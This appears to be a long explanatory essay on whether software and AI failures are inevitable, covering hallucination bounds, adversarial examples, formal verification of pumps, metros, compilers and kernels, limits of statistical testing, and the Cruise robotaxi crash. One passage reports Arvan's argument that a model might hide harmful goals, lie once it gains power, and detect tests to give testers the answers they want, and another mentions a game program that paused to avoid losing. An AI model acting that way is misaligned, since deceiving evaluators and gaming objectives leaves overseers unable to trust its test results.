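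They then prove that some training method can make the error rate as low as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are, given enough correct examples drawn from the same mix of questions that users will ask. The method in their proof memorises the answers to short questions and returns a blank for anything it has not seen. It works because long questions are rare and, with enough data, nearly every short question has appeared. But with an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, their formula requires more than 10^30 examples. They do not propose this as a practical method, and they say that useful assumptions about language would reduce the number. Their result shows that diagonalization does not imply frequent errors, but it does not show that any existing model's error rate is negligible.

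Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, do derive an error rate. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which a model cannot work out from other facts. If 20% of the facts in a large sample appear exactly once, the chance that the next fact will be new is also about 20%, by a method of estimation that goes back to Turing. A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match how often things occur, so it must give about 20% of its probability to statements that it has not seen. It has no means of telling which of these are true, and almost all plausible statements of this kind are false. Therefore

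hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training data grow and as false alternatives increasingly outnumber true ones. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in experiments that the size of the relation varied considerably with the model and the data, so the formula is a poor basis for precise predictions.

This result is a stronger reason than diagonalization to expect errors in use, because it concerns how often they occur, but it covers fewer cases. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about arithmetic or about facts that appear many times in its training data. They also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because developers can train a model further to produce fewer falsehoods, though this makes it less well calibrated.

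In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only the initial training on text. Their counterexample is a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They think finished chatbots still guess partly because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They suggest deducting points for errors. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, a guess with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so a model would do better to answer "I don't know" and score zero.

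Whether "I don't know" counts as a failure depends on the task. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) counts silence or refusal as failure, and gives the example of asking a model for a sentence it cannot generate. No system can satisfy that request, but declining it harms nobody. An X-ray classifier can pass an unclear image to a radiologist, who loses a few minutes. A self-driving car at full speed has no one to pass the decision to, so declining to answer helps only if the car has a safe way to stop.

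### When a failing input turns up in use

The chance of a failure in use depends on how many inputs a system receives and what fraction of them cause it to fail. Diagonalization does not determine that fraction. Suppose it is one in a billion, as in the example of the thirty questions. A clinic that asks 1,000 questions a day for 20 years has about a 0.7% chance of getting a wrong answer in that time. A service that answers a billion questions a day has a 63% chance of giving one on any day.

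An attacker can make a rare failure common by searching for the inputs that cause it. Suppose an image consists of 150,528 numbers and lies near a flat boundary between two labels. Random noise would have to be about 388 times as large as the smallest change that crosses the boundary to have a one-in-six chance of crossing it, because most of the noise points in irrelevant directions. A classifier can therefore work correctly through years of dust and bad lighting and still fail the first time someone calculates the right change. The attacker can often choose the wrong label, too. In experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, forcing a particular wrong label took on average about two to four times the mean squared change needed when any wrong label would do.

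Those researchers could use the internal workings of the models they attacked. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an adversarial example may exist but be too hard to compute, for instance because the attacker cannot see how the classifier works. The danger is therefore greatest where people have the means and a reason to search for such examples, as with spam filters and malware detectors.

A search can find faults in a model even when no one is attacking the model. A program that tries millions of candidate drugs and keeps those a model rates as safest will tend to select drugs whose safety the model has overestimated. The program that paused a game to avoid losing exploited its objective in a similar way. In such cases, the error rate on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to the error rate on the inputs the search selects. A proof that covers every input, like the one for the drug pump,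 still holds because it includes those inputs.

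## Can software be built that never fails?

The proof that a drug pump never delivers more than 10 units an hour covered a five-line program. Engineers have completed similar proofs for software that drives trains and runs computers. The method, called formal verification, can rule out every fault of a specified kind. People have still found faults in verified systems, mostly in parts the engineers had assumed were correct.

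### How a machine checks every run

Formal verification needs a specification (an exact statement of what must always be true), a mathematical model of the program, and a proof that every possible run of the model meets the specification. A computer checks each step of the proof. Suppose the pump's makers also want a daily limit. Their specification is that the pump never delivers more than 60 units between one midnight and the next.

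The program stores one number, t, the total delivered since midnight. Every hour it receives a request for r units, where r is a whole number from 0 to 10, and follows these rules:

1. At midnight, set t to 0.
2. If t + r is at most 60, deliver r units and add r to t.
3. Otherwise, deliver nothing.

The proof has two parts. When the pump starts, t is 0, which is within the limit. Now suppose that t is at most 60 before some step. Rule 1 sets it to 0, rule 2 changes it only if the new total is at most 60, and rule 3 doesn't change it, so t is still at most 60 afterwards. The statement that t is at most 60 is true at the start and stays true after every step, so computer scientists call it an invariant. It remains true after any number of steps, so the proof applies however long the pump runs.

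There are only 61 × 11 = 671 combinations of t and r, so a computer could try them all. Real programs have far too many combinations to try, so the computer uses algebra to check whole groups of them at once. If the programmer had made rule 2 check only whether t was at most 60, the proof would fail, because with t = 55 and r = 10 the pump would deliver the dose and the total would reach 65.

The correct program can still harm a patient. Because the specification limits the dose per calendar day, the program can deliver 10 units in each of the last six hours before midnight and each of the first six hours after, a total of 120 units in twelve hours. The proof contains no mistake, but the doctor presumably wanted the limit to apply to any 24-hour period.

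### The driverless trains of Paris

RATP, which runs the Paris Métro, turned to formal verification in the 1980s after track trials revealed unsafe behaviour in SACEM, its first software-based train control system. SACEM had already passed its planned tests. Experts then wrote a mathematical model of the code and found about 20 unsafe scenarios, which engineers corrected before the system entered service in 1989 (Bonvoisin, 2017, *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*).

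RATP therefore required the supplier of Line 14, a driverless line that opened in October 1998, to use a technique called the B method for its safety software. Developers who use B start with an abstract specification and add detail in stages until they have something close to code. At each stage they prove that the more detailed version still meets the requirements of the one before. For Line 14 they wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, from which tools generated 86,000 lines of code in the programming language Ada. (Bonvoisin's slides give 150,000 lines, perhaps because they include blank lines and comments.)

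The builders reported that nobody found a bug in testing or in service after the proofs were complete. David Bonvoisin, the head of RATP's reliability and safety division, wrote in 2016 that the software had never needed modification (Bonvoisin, 2016, in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*). That record has since ended because Siemens Mobility replaced the system to extend the line and increase its capacity. The new system carried its first passengers on 26 February 2024 (Siemens Mobility, 2024, *Metro line 14 in Paris*).

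These reports come from the operator and the builders, who have an interest in the method's reputation, and Bonvoisin's covers only the first 18 years. The software may also have contained a fault that no train ever triggered. Line 14 is well known because it succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate what share of verified programs do as well. But it is a counterexample to the idea that large programs always show dangerous faults if people use them for long enough. RATP also has some evidence about the method beyond Line 14. It later applied its own proof tools to train software from several suppliers, and Bonvoisin reports that the tools found unsafe bugs every time, all of which the suppliers' usual checks had missed.

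### A compiler and a kernel

A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions for a processor, so a fault in the compiler can introduce a fault into a correct program. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, has a machine-checked proof that if it accepts a program, and the program never does anything that C leaves undefined, the resulting instructions behave as the source code specifies. The proof does not cover mistakes in the source code, which remain after translation.

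In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah described three years of testing 11 compilers with randomly generated C programs. They found faults in all of them and reported 325 in total. CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, had six faults that produced wrong code without a warning, all in a part that the proof did not cover. The researchers traced another problem to the mathematical description of one processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the compiler. The researchers tested the new version for about six years of processor time, and it was the only compiler they tested that never produced wrong code.

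Regehr, a computer scientist, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and again found no wrong translations. GCC, a widely used compiler without such a proof, mistranslated one program in the first million and none in the second. By then, random testing showed almost no difference between the two compilers, but CompCert's proof is a reason to trust it on programs that nobody has tried.

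The other famous case is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the central program that controls what a computer's other programs can do). It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of lower-level code. Its developers proved that the C code always follows a specification of the kernel's behaviour, which implies that the kernel never crashes. They also ruled out whole classes of common error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

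The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and the lower-level code were correct. Heiser (2026) writes that the compiler probably contains bugs because it is a huge program. He also calls the ambiguity of C's rules a real problem, since the compiler is not guaranteed to interpret the language as the proofs do. The developers have since proved that the translated instructions match the C code on two types of processor, so a compiler bug would not invalidate the proof there (Trustworthy Systems, *The seL4 verification project*). The proof that programs cannot read each other's secrets does not cover timing leaks, in which one program infers a secret from how long an operation takes (seL4, *What the Proofs Assume*). The developers have also not verified every configuration of the kernel, and Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns users not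 to equate "verified" with "0 bugs". Heiser describes seL4 as "bug-free in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)".

### Faults at the edge of the proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues investigated how often such assumptions are false. They examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Each came with a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

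| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that links the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | A server could stop filtering out duplicate requests and still pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool approved incorrect programs after the proving software had crashed |
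| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the linking code could make servers crash or hang, a serious failure for systems meant to keep working when one computer breaks. The bugs in the specifications and tools did not cause failures in the existing servers, but they would have allowed a faulty server to pass verification. IronFleet's developers disputed one of these bugs because they had never understood their specification to exclude duplicate requests, though a user who expected it to do so would still have been disappointed.

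The researchers searched for more than eight months. They looked specifically for mistakes in the verified protocols, where unverified systems of this kind often have them, but found none. They also found no bugs in the linking code of IronFleet, the system with the fewest unverified parts. Three prototypes are a small sample, but as with CompCert, the faults were outside the parts the proofs covered. The linking code was typically only a few hundred lines long, so Fonseca and colleagues built tests for it, the specifications and the tools. These tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

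The software that checks a proof can also be wrong. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reports that Coq, which checks CompCert's proof, has had about one critical bug a year. One let users prove a false statement by defining a data type with more than 255 variants. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that such a bug has hidden a fault in CompCert, because its developers would have had to trigger the bug by accident, in a way that escaped both inspection and testing.

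### How sure can anyone be that a program has no faults?

Formal verification can support a claim that a program is probably free of faults. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) compares such a claim with a measured failure rate, for a system on an aircraft type that will make 3.6 million flights in total. Evidence that the system fails at most once in ten million flights guarantees only about a 70% chance that it will complete all of those flights without failure. A 90% probability that the system has no relevant fault guarantees at least a 90% chance.

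Bertolino and Strigini find it plausible in two kinds of case that software has a more than 90% chance of never failing. In the first, the program does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a limit, and engineers have checked it thoroughly. In the second, only particular kinds of failure count, and a proof rules them out. They think word processors and large telephone exchanges are so complex that their chance of being free of defects is negligible. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, similarly holds that sufficiently simple software can be perfect, but that no one can ever be certain it is.

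An exact probability that a program has no faults is harder to justify. An assessor would want to know how often similar proofs for similar programs had failed to exclude a fault. Bertolino and Strigini think this could be calculated in principle, but they noted in 1998 that nobody was collecting the statistics. They also recommend realistic tests even for software that is probably perfect, because one test can expose a fault that causes a failure every time.

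### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is a program too, and engineers can prove things about it. It computes its output through layers of simple units. In a common design, each unit adds up its inputs with various weights, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and two units:

- a = max(0, x − y)
- b = max(0, y − x)

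The output is a + b, and the property to prove is that it never exceeds 1. A quick method is to calculate the range of each unit separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so this method shows only that the output is at most 2, which doesn't prove the property. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least y, then b is 0 and the output is a, which is at most 1. If x is less than y, then a is 0 and the output is b, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, so the property is true for every input.

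Splitting can require too much computation because each unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could have up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Practical verifiers therefore split only when calculating ranges isn't enough.

The standard test case is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 units and receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It chooses between "clear of conflict" and four turns. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved, for instance, that some of these networks never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching, within specified ranges of distance and speed. It also found an input that violated another desired property. The paper proved that the general verification problem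 is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take enormously long in the worst cases.

Verifiers have improved a great deal. By 2025 a leading one, α,β-CROWN, could prove some properties of image networks with millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The largest language models have at least hundreds of billions. The properties are also modest, typically that no change below a certain size to a given image alters the network's answer. A hospital could verify this for 1,000 stored X-rays and still have no guarantee about a new patient's X-ray. If the network's answer for a stored image is wrong, the proof shows only that it stays wrong under small changes to the image.

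Larger verifiers would not remove this difficulty, because nobody can write down exactly which images show pneumonia. ACAS Xu is easier to specify because its inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can state in numbers what "close ahead and approaching" means. But a proof that the network gives the right advice does not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision, which also depends on how accurate the sensors are and how fast the aircraft turns.

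### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs to those effects in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers of AI for safety-critical roles provide a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. If a simpler program checks a large network's actions before they take effect, as in the drug pump, the proof need not cover the network's inner workings.

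Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that nobody has an adequate model of the physical world. Proving that an AI's medical advice is safe would require a model of the human body and detailed measurements of the patient, and neither exists in the necessary form. Bertolino and Strigini raised this kind of objection before the proposal was made, citing arguments from the 1980s that a proof about a program concerns an abstract object and not the physical computer that runs it. RATP's experience with metros, which are much simpler to model than hospitals, also gives the objection some support. After 25 years of success with proofs about software, Bonvoisin wrote that RATP could almost regard safety-critical software as mastered, but that this was "by far, not the case for the system level".

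Proponents reply that the model can be incomplete and inexact, as long as it is pessimistic enough to allow for everything the real world might do. Take the pump that delivers at most 10 units an hour, without the daily limit, and suppose that more than 250 units in the body is dangerous. Nobody knows exactly how fast a given patient clears the drug, but doctors may be confident that it is at least 5% of the remaining amount each hour. The amount in the body then never exceeds 10/0.05 = 200 units, whatever the AI requests, and proving this requires no detailed model of the patient's body. (These figures are invented.)

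But if a patient with failing kidneys clears only 2% an hour, the amount can rise towards 10/0.02 = 500 units, and it passes the 250-unit limit with the 35th full dose. The proof was still correct for the patients it covered. The designers could widen the range to include this patient, but to stay within the limit they would have to cut the maximum dose to 5 units an hour, which may be too little for someone with healthy kidneys. A more pessimistic model extends the guarantee to more cases but makes the system less useful, and the guarantee still covers only the dangers that somebody thought to include.

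Proponents also suggest comparing the model's predictions with measurements while the system runs, and switching to a safe fallback if the two do not match. A blood test after a few hours could show that the patient is clearing the drug too slowly, and the pump could stop long before the 35th dose. This works if the measurement comes in time and stopping is safe. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers would also have to prove that the fallback is safe, using a model that does not depend on the assumption that turned out to be false.

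## How much can testing and past success tell us about future failure?

A proof covers only the requirements and assumptions that somebody wrote down, so engineers also test systems and record how they perform in use. A long run without failure is good evidence that failures are rare. But the most dangerous jobs require failures to be so rare that nobody can run a test long enough to show that they are.

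### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on any one trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failure is (1 − p)^n, or about exp(−np). If p were 3/n, this chance would be exp(−3), or about 5%. After n trials without failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

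The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the failure probability p were above 3/n, a run of n successes would happen less than one time in twenty. The 95% is not the probability that this particular system is good enough, because that also depends on what people knew about the system before the test.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives the general formula. To show that a system's probability of failure per demand is at most p, it must pass about ln(20)/p, or 3/p, tests without failing for 95% confidence, and ln(100)/p, or 4.6/p, for 99%. Showing that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands therefore takes about 3,000 successful tests at 95% confidence and 4,600 at 99%. That much testing is practical for some systems. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, testers put the computerised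 reactor shutdown system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a similar claim.

Road deaths are much rarer than one in 1,000 trips. The United States had 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the required distance would grow to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die if the cars were as safe as human drivers. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher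 than that of human drivers.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. But a fleet that large usually consists of cars that customers already use, and Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what developers could show before selling the cars.

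### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for each system is far harder to test. The rule of three requires 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Even a whole fleet's record is too short. Rushby's 1,000 aircraft would fly about 100 million hours, and if none had such a failure, their record would support an upper bound of about one failure per 33 million hours, which is 30 times the allowed rate.

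Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could save time by repairing faults and extrapolating from the improvement. They used data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which one program's chance of failing on an input dropped from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The decline was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A program that receives ten inputs a second would need a failure chance of about 3 in 10^15 per input to meet the target. If the line continued, engineers would reach this after removing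 23 faults, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Relying on the worst-case bound N/(eT) would be no quicker, since a program with ten initial faults would need 3.7 billion hours of use and repair to reach one failure per billion hours.

Systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly are an exception. If a system gets one input a day in use, and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at Butler and Finelli's target drops to 1.3 years. Flight-control software gets ten or more inputs a second, so this doesn't shorten its testing.

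Adams's data on IBM products help explain why the last faults take so long to find. Each of the rarest faults appears about once in 5,000 years of use, so testers would need about 15,000 years of realistic use to have a 95% chance of triggering a particular one.

Cobb and Mills (1990) calculated in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* that the two most rarely triggered groups of faults accounted for 61.6% of the repairs to these products but only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would see. The two most often triggered groups accounted for 1.4% of the repairs and 53.7% of the failures. Early repairs can therefore improve a program a great deal, while later ones hardly change it. If 1,000 of the most rarely triggered faults remain, together they cause a failure about once in five years, and removing one lowers that rate by a thousandth. *Software reliability*, a report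 on an experiment that ran programs repeatedly on random inputs, also found that individual errors had widely varying failure rates.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but a buyer may want to know the probability that a system will keep working for another year. Calculating this requires a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. Bayes' rule then updates those probabilities using the test results.

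Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software-reliability researchers in London, did this calculation in 1993. Suppose that every failure rate λ is equally plausible at first (a uniform prior). A system with rate λ has a chance exp(−λT) of running for T hours without failure. If it does so, Bayes' rule multiplies the plausibility of each λ by exp(−λT), and scaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives a probability density of T × exp(−λT). The chance of surviving t more hours at rate λ is exp(−λt). Averaging this over all possible rates gives

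∫ T × exp(−λT) × exp(−λt) dλ = T/(T + t)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. If t = T, the answer is one half. A system that has run for ten years without failure has an even chance of running for another ten, and a 9% chance of running for another hundred. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it must already have completed a billion. Littlewood and Strigini therefore agreed with Butler and Finelli that testing cannot show reliability of this order.

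The formula also makes eventual failure look certain, because T/(T + t) approaches zero as t grows. This result comes from the uniform prior, not from the test. The prior gives zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, so anyone who uses it assumes from the start that the system can fail.

Other priors give very different answers from the same test. Suppose a program has handled 1,000 demands without failure:

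| Belief before the test | Chance of surviving 1,000 more demands | Chance of surviving a million more |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 50% | 0.1% |
| 50% chance of no fault; otherwise as above | 99.95% | 99.9% |
| 50% chance of no fault; otherwise it fails once in 10,000 demands | 95.5% | 52.5% |

Under the belief in the second row, a faulty program would usually fail within a few demands, so 1,000 successes almost rule out a fault. Under the belief in the third row, a faulty program would pass the same test about 90% of the time, so the successes raise the probability that there is no fault only from 50% to 52.5%. Adams's data suggest that the third row is closer to real software, which often contains faults that ordinary testing would not reveal.

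Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to avoid relying on a prior that nobody can justify. An assessor states only a few probabilities that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior consistent with them that gives the worst answer. Salako and Muhammad compare this method with using a uniform prior, for an assessor who wants a 99% chance that a program will handle its next 46 demands without failure. With the uniform prior, the program must first handle 4,602 demands without failure.

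Now suppose the assessor keeps only three of the probabilities that the uniform prior implies:

- a one in a million chance that the program's failure probability is at most one in a million;
- a chance of just under one in 10,000 that it is between one in a million and one in 10,000;
- the remaining chance, about 99.99%, that it is higher.

The program must then handle 46,861 demands without failure, about ten times as many. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, the worst prior puts almost all its probability on a failure chance of about 1 in 4,200. A much less reliable program would be even less likely to have passed the test, and a much more reliable one would be less likely to fail on the next 46 demands.

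A failure during the test raises the requirement to 9,229 demands in total with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the conservative method. If the assessor's beliefs are vaguer, for example because the middle range extends to one in 1,000, then after a single failure the assessor can't reach the 99% however many successes follow. The conservative method shows how much of the assessor's confidence came from the test and how much from assumptions, but it can't make a short test provide as much evidence as a long one.

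### Can a sample represent unlimited situations?

Some critics think testing language models is hopeless because people can ask them anything. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that tests cover only a tiny part of the infinitely many situations a model could encounter. He adds that models have never had power over humanity, for instance by controlling critical infrastructure, so no safety test has explored how they would behave if they did. He thinks studying a model's internal workings does not solve the problem, because researchers can still observe those workings in only a few situations.

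A small sample can measure a failure rate accurately even when the number of possible inputs is huge. A pollster who questions 1,000 randomly chosen voters gets nearly the same margin of error in a country of one million as in a country of 100 million. Similarly, if reviewers check 3,000 conversations drawn at random from a chatbot's real use and find no dangerous answer, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the chatbot's real conversations contains one. This calculation, called the rule of three, depends on the number of conversations checked, not the number of possible prompts. Prompts that nobody sends don't affect the rate. Cobb and Mills recommended this kind of sampling for ordinary software, and estimated that choosing tests in proportion to expected use increases the average time to failure 21 times as effectively as trying to cover every path through the program.

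The reply answers the claim that a small sample can tell us nothing, but one failure in 1,000 may still be far too many. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could give nearly 1,000 dangerous answers daily without contradicting the reviewers' result.

Arvan has another argument that does not depend on sample size. He compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with the rule "tell humans the truth until you gain power at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie". Both rules fit every observation made before that date. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later one. He concludes that no research can show which rule a model has learned until it is too late.

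The observations fit both rules equally well, so they leave the odds between them unchanged. But this does not make the rules equally probable. A pocket calculator's past sums also fit the rule "add correctly until 2030", and people disregard that rule because they know how calculators work. The infinite number of bad rules that fit the data does not help Arvan's argument either, because their total probability can still be small. To start behaving badly, an unchanged model would also need some sign in its input that the date had arrived or that it had gained power, and testers can put false signs like these in their tests.

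Arvan does give a reason to take the deceptive rule seriously. He thinks that models learn to reason strategically, and that a model with harmful goals would do best to hide them until it could act on them. If training often produces such models, a good test record is weak evidence of safety, because a deceptive model would do as well on the tests as a safe one. The logical argument cannot show how often training produces them, because that depends on how models learn.

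### When test results stop applying

According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the international safety standard IEC 61508 sets conditions for statistical testing of systems like the one at Sizewell B. The tests must have the same mix of demands as real use and be independent of each other, and the testers must be able to recognise every failure. These conditions are much easier to meet for a reactor's shutdown system than for a language model.

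In one of their examples, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, which shows with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most about one in 1,000. One class is so rare that it gets only six of the tests. Six successes are compatible with a failure probability of up to 39% in that class, which hardly matters while the class makes up 0.2% of use. But if its share rises to 10.2%, the upper limit for the whole system becomes 0.102 × 0.39, or about 4%, which is 40 times higher even though the software has not changed. Testers can guard against this by adding 300 tests to each class, which preserves the original limit as long as no class's share grows by more than ten percentage points.

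Testers can set a limit on how often a system will fail only for the kinds of use they have thought of. If people begin to use a chatbot for something the tests did not include, the results set no limit on how often it will fail at that task. Sampling does not answer this part of Arvan's objection. A test of how a model writes emails is a poor guide to how the same model would run a power grid.

Test results also apply only to the version tested. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most of the failures he traced came from an attempt to fix an earlier one. At a nuclear plant, engineers who find a failure during statistical testing correct the software and start the tests again from the beginning. A company that updated its driverless cars every few months would never finish a 12.5-year test of one version. It could argue that the new version is close enough to the old one for earlier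 miles to count, but it would need evidence about the change itself, which is harder to get for a retrained neural network than for a small correction to a conventional program.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for a shutdown system because operators reset it after each use, so it starts each demand in the same state. But a program that keeps information between tasks may carry an error from one task into a later one. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the conservative estimates. Failures are also easy to recognise when the only correct response is to shut down the reactor. A reviewer reading a chatbot's medical advice may miss a plausible mistake and so count too few failures.

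Finally, the system must behave under test as it does in use. An ordinary program should respond to a simulated emergency as it would to a real one if its inputs are the same. Arvan claims that language models detect when someone is testing them and give the answers they predict the testers want. If a model can tell tests from real use, it may behave differently in each, so even a million successful tests would set no limit on its failure rate in use. Reviewers can avoid this problem by sampling conversations with real users, but only for jobs in which it is acceptable to discover a failure after it has happened.

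## Why do failures surprise designers, and are accidents in complex systems unavoidable?

Testers can try only the situations somebody has thought of, so failures that surprise designers often begin in situations nobody anticipated. The cause may be a requirement nobody wrote down, parts that work alone but not together, or a safety measure that itself causes harm. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that engineers cannot remove such surprises from certain complex technologies. Other researchers point to organisations that run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents.

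### Missing requirements and mismatched parts

In 1993 Robyn Lutz studied software errors that testers had found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft (*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, summarised by the blogger acolyer, 2017). She counted 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each one, she asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake had caused it, and what in the development process had made that mistake likely.

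In about half of these errors, the software had the necessary function but carried it out wrongly. In others, it lacked an operation, often a check that incoming data were plausible, or used the wrong value for a limit. The main human cause of all these errors was a misunderstanding of the requirements, and nearly half of the misunderstandings involved a requirement that nobody had identified. For example, a drug pump's specification might cover a request for a dose but not what to do if the hospital's network delivers the same request twice, so the pump could give two doses while following its specification.

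Errors in how parts fit together, by contrast, came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and seldom within one. For instance, programmers might not know how a piece of hardware behaved because nobody had documented it.

Testers caught all these errors before the software went into service, so Lutz's figures show where dangerous faults come from but not how often they survive testing. NASA (2023) examined 55 serious software incidents from past aerospace projects. Absent code, which includes missing requirements and situations the software could not handle, caused 40% of them. Only 18% fell within the software discipline, so better programming alone would probably not have prevented most of them. A longer planning stage may not be enough either. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity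 Systems*, report that engineers continue to discover requirements for complicated systems such as spacecraft after putting them into service.

However, the same kinds of mistake recur. NASA (2026) reviewed software-related hazards across its programmes and found that they had consistent causes. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, looked for the causes of spacecraft accidents in the organisations behind them. She lists flawed decisions, poor reporting of problems and an ineffective safety programme as causes of the loss of the shuttle Challenger. A particular failure can therefore surprise a system's designers even though its general kind is familiar.

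### The robotaxi that pulled over

Software that handles emergencies is hard to specify because it has to work when something else has already gone wrong. According to *Safety expertise* (2023), a set of slides on aviation and other accidents, the software involved has usually met its specification. Where the specification was wrong, the mistake often concerned fault handling. On one Boeing 777, the fault-management software put an accelerometer already known to be faulty back into service.

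The best-documented case in AI involves Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street against the signal when a car with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

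Cruise (2024) published an analysis of the accident that it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering firm. Exponent reconstructed how the car came to move again:

1. Just before the impact, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the car's lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light.
2. From this incomplete information, the collision software placed her beside the car and classified the impact as a side collision.
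3. It therefore chose to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the position and the car moved off.
5. The woman's body resisted the movement and one of the wheels slipped. The mismatch between the wheels triggered a response meant for malfunctions, which stopped the car.

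Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. Yet when Cruise recalled the collision software a month after the accident, its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) listed all 950 copies as defective. Both can be right if Exponent meant that the program ran as its developers had written it. The fault would then be in the specification.

Philip Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes parts of the official account in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman, and that a human driver probably could not have. Koopman stresses that Exponent also found the car would have avoided her entirely if it had started braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It started braking half a second after she landed. He is even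 more critical of the car's second movement, when it pulled over after the impact. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. He suspects that the designers wanted cars to clear the road quickly because people had complained about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic.

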